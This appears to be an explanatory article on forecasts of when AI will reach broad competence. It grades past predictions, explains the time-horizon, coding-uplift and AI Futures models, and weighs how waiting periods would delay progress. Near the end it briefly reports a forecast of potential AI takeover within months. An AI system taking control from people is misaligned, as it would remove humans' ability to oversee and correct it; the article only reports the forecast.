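LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted the advance, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

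Cotra's record on more varied abilities is much better. In January she also made ten concrete forecasts, giving five of them about an 80% chance of coming true during 2026 and the other five about 20%. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2).

Judging by Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI could do roughly four of the tasks in the forecast by mid-August. It had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and proved results worthy of a top journal, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra wasn't sure whether an agent could manage a child's birthday party.

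She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule. Four had been met, compared with the five she expected, with more than four months left, which suggests that she was somewhat too cautious. However, she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

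### Company leaders

Company leaders have made the boldest forecasts. Elon Musk said in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Dario Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. *Introducing LEAP* compares these statements with the experts' median forecasts, which are for slower progress.

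The anonymous scorecard *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had graded five prominent forecasts by August and marked four as misses. The misses were Musk's forecast, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would replace radiologists. The scorecard covers the most publicized predictions, so it doesn't measure how accurate leaders usually are. It also grades a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true.

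Todd judges the forecasts less harshly, suggesting that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. But allowing up to three times as long makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. Musk's one-year prediction, for example, couldn't be judged wrong until the end of 2027.

The deadline for Anthropic's official forecast is near. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that in March 2025 the company told the US government it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners' abilities in most disciplines. AI has reached something like that level in parts of mathematics. But AI still depended on people for the most important work in AI research when METR examined Anthropic in October.

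### Money, work and public opinion

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In one survey, 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the companies had $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, which was the most growth many forecasters assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion at the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had already reached $100 billion by July.

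Another forecast looks like an underestimate mainly because its starting value was later revised upward. Todd writes that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that panellists had seen a starting value of 2%, which researchers later revised to 4.1% for November 2024. The panellists therefore expected use to double. If the later figures are comparable, it rose only about 1.4-fold, so the panellists overestimated growth.

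Forecasters have also overestimated some changes. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. According to Open Philanthropy, participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Most forecasters expected no large effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

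The record is uneven partly because a company can release a better model to all its customers at once, while jobs and political priorities depend on millions of separate decisions. Revenue is an intermediate case, because customers can start paying for AI before they reorganise their work.

### How the pace of *AI 2027* was calculated

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Because it includes many dated figures, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, could check it early. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means progress kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. If the scenario had a score rising by 20 points over some period and it actually rose by 13, the multiplier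 would be about 0.65.

They then grouped the predictions by subject and combined the groups, which gave a pace of roughly 65% in February. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To see why grouping matters, suppose ten predictions about computing power each have a multiplier of 1 and one about company value has a multiplier of 0.3. The average of all 11 predictions is 0.94, but the average of the two groups is 0.65. A preliminary update in July, with more data, raised the overall figure to about 75%.

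The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The time horizon forecast therefore looks accurate when judged by the model but too fast when judged by the graph.

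If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's speed, automated coding would arrive about 32 months after the scenario's publication, in late 2027, rather than after 21 months. At 75%, it would arrive after 28 months. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

Even so, *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers found extreme, has been closer to events than most surveys. Progress has been 25% to 35% slower than in the scenario, which is a small error compared with the researchers' forecast on mathematics, which was apparently off by 28 years. However, the boldest claims in *AI 2027* have not yet been tested.

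### One wrong number in a long forecast

In 2020 Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive. She used several biological comparisons, including the workings of the human brain and the whole of evolution, to estimate the computation needed to train it. She then projected when a developer could afford that computation, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods. Her median estimate was around 2050.

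A retrospective discussion at Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, pointed out that misestimating one parameter can ruin such a project. An example is the rate at which methods improve. Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve every two to three years. Halving every 2.5 years reduces it fourfold in five years. Many researchers now estimate a threefold gain each year, which would reduce it 243-fold (3^5) over the same period, and even a twofold yearly gain would reduce it 32-fold. Because the error compounds every year, a model can describe the causes of progress well and still give a date that is decades off.

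One reader had long suspected that people forecast early dates for AGI because they hope to live to see it. The reader now thought that forecasts had instead been biased toward late dates, and had found that guessing at forecasters' motives was generally misleading.

### Why good short-range forecasts don't settle the date

The evidence so far gives little support for adopting the date for broad competence given by whoever best predicted the past two years. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

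People who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who expects AGI to take several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards full automation, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not resolve it.

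Suppose two forecasters correctly predict that time horizons will double every 3.6 months from 27 hours. One thinks broad competence requires a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and the other ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The first expects it in less than ten months and the second in nearly three years, yet their short-range records would be identical. A third forecaster could have the same record but give no date, because they think time horizons leave out something essential, such as learning on the job.

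The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the evidence does. Researchers in the 2023 survey predicted that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that they could not do the same for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first.

People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about AI in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. ARC Prize made a similar mistake when it expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people in unfamiliar games.

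Short-range accuracy is still useful for ruling out accounts of how AI improves. The results of 2026, for example, count against the view that language models would soon stop improving at mathematics. But several accounts that predicted those results imply dates for broadly competent AI that are many years apart, because they differ on whether the gains will last and how far they will spread.

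## When do current forecasts expect broad competence?

Current forecasts for AI that can do most intellectual work range from 2027 to about 2050. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected a comparable milestone in 2050. The gap is partly due to different definitions, but the two groups mainly disagree about how soon AI will take over AI research and how quickly it will then take over other work.

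### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest way to get a date is to pick a task length that seems to require broad competence, such as a working year (about 2,000 hours), and extend METR's trend until models reach it. In November 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours. A working year is about 74 times that, or about 6.2 doublings. That would take 22 months at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or 43 months at the long-run pace of seven months per doubling.

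The 80% rows below start from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, on the assumption that it grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year, 50% success | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten working years, 50% success | 9.5 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| One working year, 80% success | 9.3 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
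| Ten working years, 80% success | 12.7 | Early 2030 | Autumn 2033 |

Making the task ten times as long adds only one to two years, about as much as switching between the two doubling times. The starting point is uncertain too. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even at the fast pace, a trend that starts from 5 hours reaches any target 13 months later than one that starts from 66 hours.

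The doubling time may also change. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Models then reach a horizon of one working year after 17 months, and the formula gives an infinite horizon after 36. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, they reach one working year after 29 months. Doubling times might shrink because someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one. But longer projects give slower feedback, and companies will find it harder to build practice tasks of that length.

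Naam wants forecasters to start from real work instead of benchmarks. The success rates that OpenAI published for its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, doubling about every five months. That trend reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year, near the end of 2030. If OpenAI's researchers work ten times as fast as METR's testers, the equivalent target is only 200 hours, which the trend reaches in mid-2029. But the implied 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, and at that growth rate it would take 25 years to reach 2,000 hours. The 80% figures are too fragile to support a date in the 2050s, but they show how much an extrapolation from real work can depend on the chosen success rate.

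All of these dates are for tasks like the ones measured, which are mostly software and research. Extending the trend to law or management needs a separate argument.

The calculation hardly accounts for adaptability. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas a person who starts a year-long job may spend months learning how the firm works. An agent that learned nothing during such a job would probably do it badly, but nobody can tell from tasks of a few hours how much this would change the trend.

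### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project simulates AI development instead of extending one line. Its best-known milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In outline, the simulation works as follows:

1. A forecaster enters estimates for the model's parameters, with a range for the uncertain ones.
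2. The leading company's effective compute grows as it gets more chips and finds better methods.
3. AI does more of the coding as effective compute grows. This speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster still.
4. When effective compute reaches the level that an Automated Coder requires, the program records the date and continues to later milestones.
5. The program repeats all this many times with different values from the forecaster's ranges, which gives a spread of dates and a median.

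The hardest number to choose is the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. In the original model, the forecaster guessed an Automated Coder's time horizon, and the model calculated how much effective compute would produce it. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, cut his guess for the 80% time horizon from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, so that change alone brings the forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

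METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to how the doubling time changes. One parameter sets whether later doublings are easier or harder than earlier ones, and varying it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. The simpler model is easier to understand and less likely to fit noise in the data, though METR accepts that a more complex one can be more accurate. METR's forecast dates from February 2026, before most of the year's evidence that AI was speeding up research.

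### Measuring how much AI speeds up engineers

In August the AI Futures Project found a better way to set the threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

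months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
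|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 instead of 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift now is 4 instead of 2 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The threshold makes little difference to the date here, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. Its weakness is that the date shifts by more than two and a half years depending on whether present uplift is taken to be 4 or 1.04. The 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's employees, and the 1.04 is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's second trial with developers.

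The doubling time also comes partly from staff reports. In seven months, the uplift reported by Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25 to 4. The gain (uplift minus one) therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months because colleagues he trusts thought growth was slower. The doubling time would still be right if employees always reported twice the real gain, but it would be too short if they became more enthusiastic as the tools became more popular.

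Coding uplift reflects adaptability more than time horizons do. Engineers at AI companies work on large programs with their own conventions and history, so an agent that could not learn these would save them less time. But the measure reflects adaptability only in programming at companies that know AI unusually well.

The forecasters also use revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI, and each forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. Customers pay for what AI does in their jobs, so this measure reflects adaptability and adoption across many industries. Revenue also rises when a company raises its profit margin or shifts chips from training to serving customers.

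Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be, because he chose the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

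### Eleven months of revisions

The authors' medians moved several years earlier during 2026. The ranges for August run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
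| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes April's forecast changes mainly to METR's revised task set, strong results from new models and a shorter estimated doubling time. The August forecasts differ more than one would expect from a shared model, because each forecaster chose his own parameters and then adjusted the result. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. His median of January 2030 is highly uncertain, since his 90th percentile is 43 years after his 10th.

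In November the milestone changed to a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a higher standard than an Automated Coder because it includes research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

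### What changed in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the revision. METR's figures imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then used several methods to estimate the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

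| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
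| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The straight-line estimate assumes that AI's research taste can be measured on a scale where human researchers sit at known points. It doesn't assume that AI will speed up research any further, so doubts about the feedback loop are not enough to dismiss it. The date from Davidson's model depends on a much stronger assumption, that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. This is one of the main points in dispute.

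To get the February date, the researchers kept only the simulated histories in which AI's effect on the pace of progress matched METR's estimate for November. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of histories would reach a 1.7-fold effect. The dates became later when the researchers also required a 1.2-fold effect in May, because the remaining histories had slower growth. A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened may have a fault that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for one but reached no firm conclusion.

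Most of the methods also depend on data from Anthropic or its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate studies would provide. The 1.7-fold figure is uncertain. At the low end of METR's plausible range, it would be about 1.2-fold, and the case for such a large revision would be much weaker.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody tried to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months before they did, since METR largely confirmed what the companies had been saying about their pace. He also thinks some forecasters are now overreacting.

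### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute ran LEAP's eighth survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and published it in June. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

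People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. If the medians are treated as one person's beliefs, the overall probability of AGI is 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050, 50% by around 2057 and 60% by 2065.

The panel's near-term forecasts help explain these late dates. The median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. When the survey opened, the best system could succeed on 80% of tasks lasting 1.5 hours. Even if that length doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Many experts must therefore have expected the trend to slow, or given it little weight. They also expected AGI to arrive about 20 years after the eight-hour milestone, so they apparently see software skill as a small part of what AGI requires.

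The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its members do not seem to change their minds quickly. When they were asked again after nine months to forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated recent progress, which is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does, though it doesn't show how much earlier.

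### Each date with its definition

The answer to the main question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, close to LEAP's dates, but the survey predates reasoning models. The 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025 for Epoch AI gave a much earlier date for a similar question.

| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
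| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
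| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Definitions explain some of the disagreement, since the researchers' own dates for two different definitions are 69 years apart. But even on nearly the same definition, Epoch AI's forecasters and the researchers differed by 17 years. Many of Epoch AI's forecasters came from a newsletter about AI, which probably attracted people who expect fast progress.

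Different definitions can't explain most of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and LEAP's. The AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts, while LEAP requires it to beat the 90th-percentile professional. This higher standard should give the AI Futures Project a later date, but its date is much earlier. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since it covers every occupation and requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and the agreement of most panellists. Together these conditions might add several years, but it is hard to see how they could add more than 20.

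Some short forecasts are about people losing control of AI rather than about broad competence. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. That might happen before AI can do an accountant's whole job or long after. Mowshowitz also separates the date when a system first exists from the date when it changes the physical world.

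### Disagreements about AI itself

Views on the feedback loop in AI research probably matter most. Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher by about three years after METR estimated how much AI was already contributing at one company. Someone who expects improvements to get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them would have no reason to change their forecast that much. They would expect progress to continue at close to its present pace, so their dates would be closer to those from plain extrapolation.

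Fully automating AI research would not immediately produce systems that can run a hospital ward. In small models, skills have carried over well between similar fields and poorly between distant ones. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to close the remaining gaps quickly, and its November forecasts leave only months between automated research and the automation of white-collar work. That is plausible for work a computer can check. But if it takes six months to learn whether a ward staffing decision was good, ten successive rounds of improvement take five years, however many AI researchers are available. Halstead allows for unknown delays like this by making the step after automated research last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. Someone who thinks slow feedback is common outside software would use a much longer minimum.

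How much learning after deployment matters depends on the milestone. An AI company could train a coding agent on its own records and retrain it every few months, so the company could probably automate much of its research with agents that learn little on the job. LEAP, by contrast, requires AI to do 90% of the tasks in every occupation. If 15% of a lawyer's tasks depend on clients' habits and office history that nobody has written down, a system that can't learn these at the firm will miss that threshold, however good it is at law. None of the forecasts in the table includes a separate estimate of how fast systems will get better at learning on the job. Forecasters who consider this a hard problem have to allow for it in their overall judgment, and two who agree about benchmarks may allow for very different delays.

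Adoption matters more for forecasts of AI's effects than for these dates, because most of the definitions describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, the level they thought most likely, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date for capable systems and still expect hospitals and courts to work much as they do now for years afterwards.

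### Deliberate delays

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they are not predictions of what will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out that year. The overall chance for 2027 is then 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, so the forecaster thinks it will probably come later, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed. LEAP's question had no such condition, so its panellists had to account for possible slowdowns in their answers.

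In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods with their existing models, then apply those methods when the training run starts.

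Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for every leading company. Lifland modelled both periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

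| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

The total delay can exceed the waiting period because the wait applies to each new model. The delay is still modest, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

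These estimates may be too high. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check even the six-week delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new starting dates. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. If a rival close behind Anthropic does not wait, the world's first Superhuman AI Researcher may arrive almost as early as it would without the rule.
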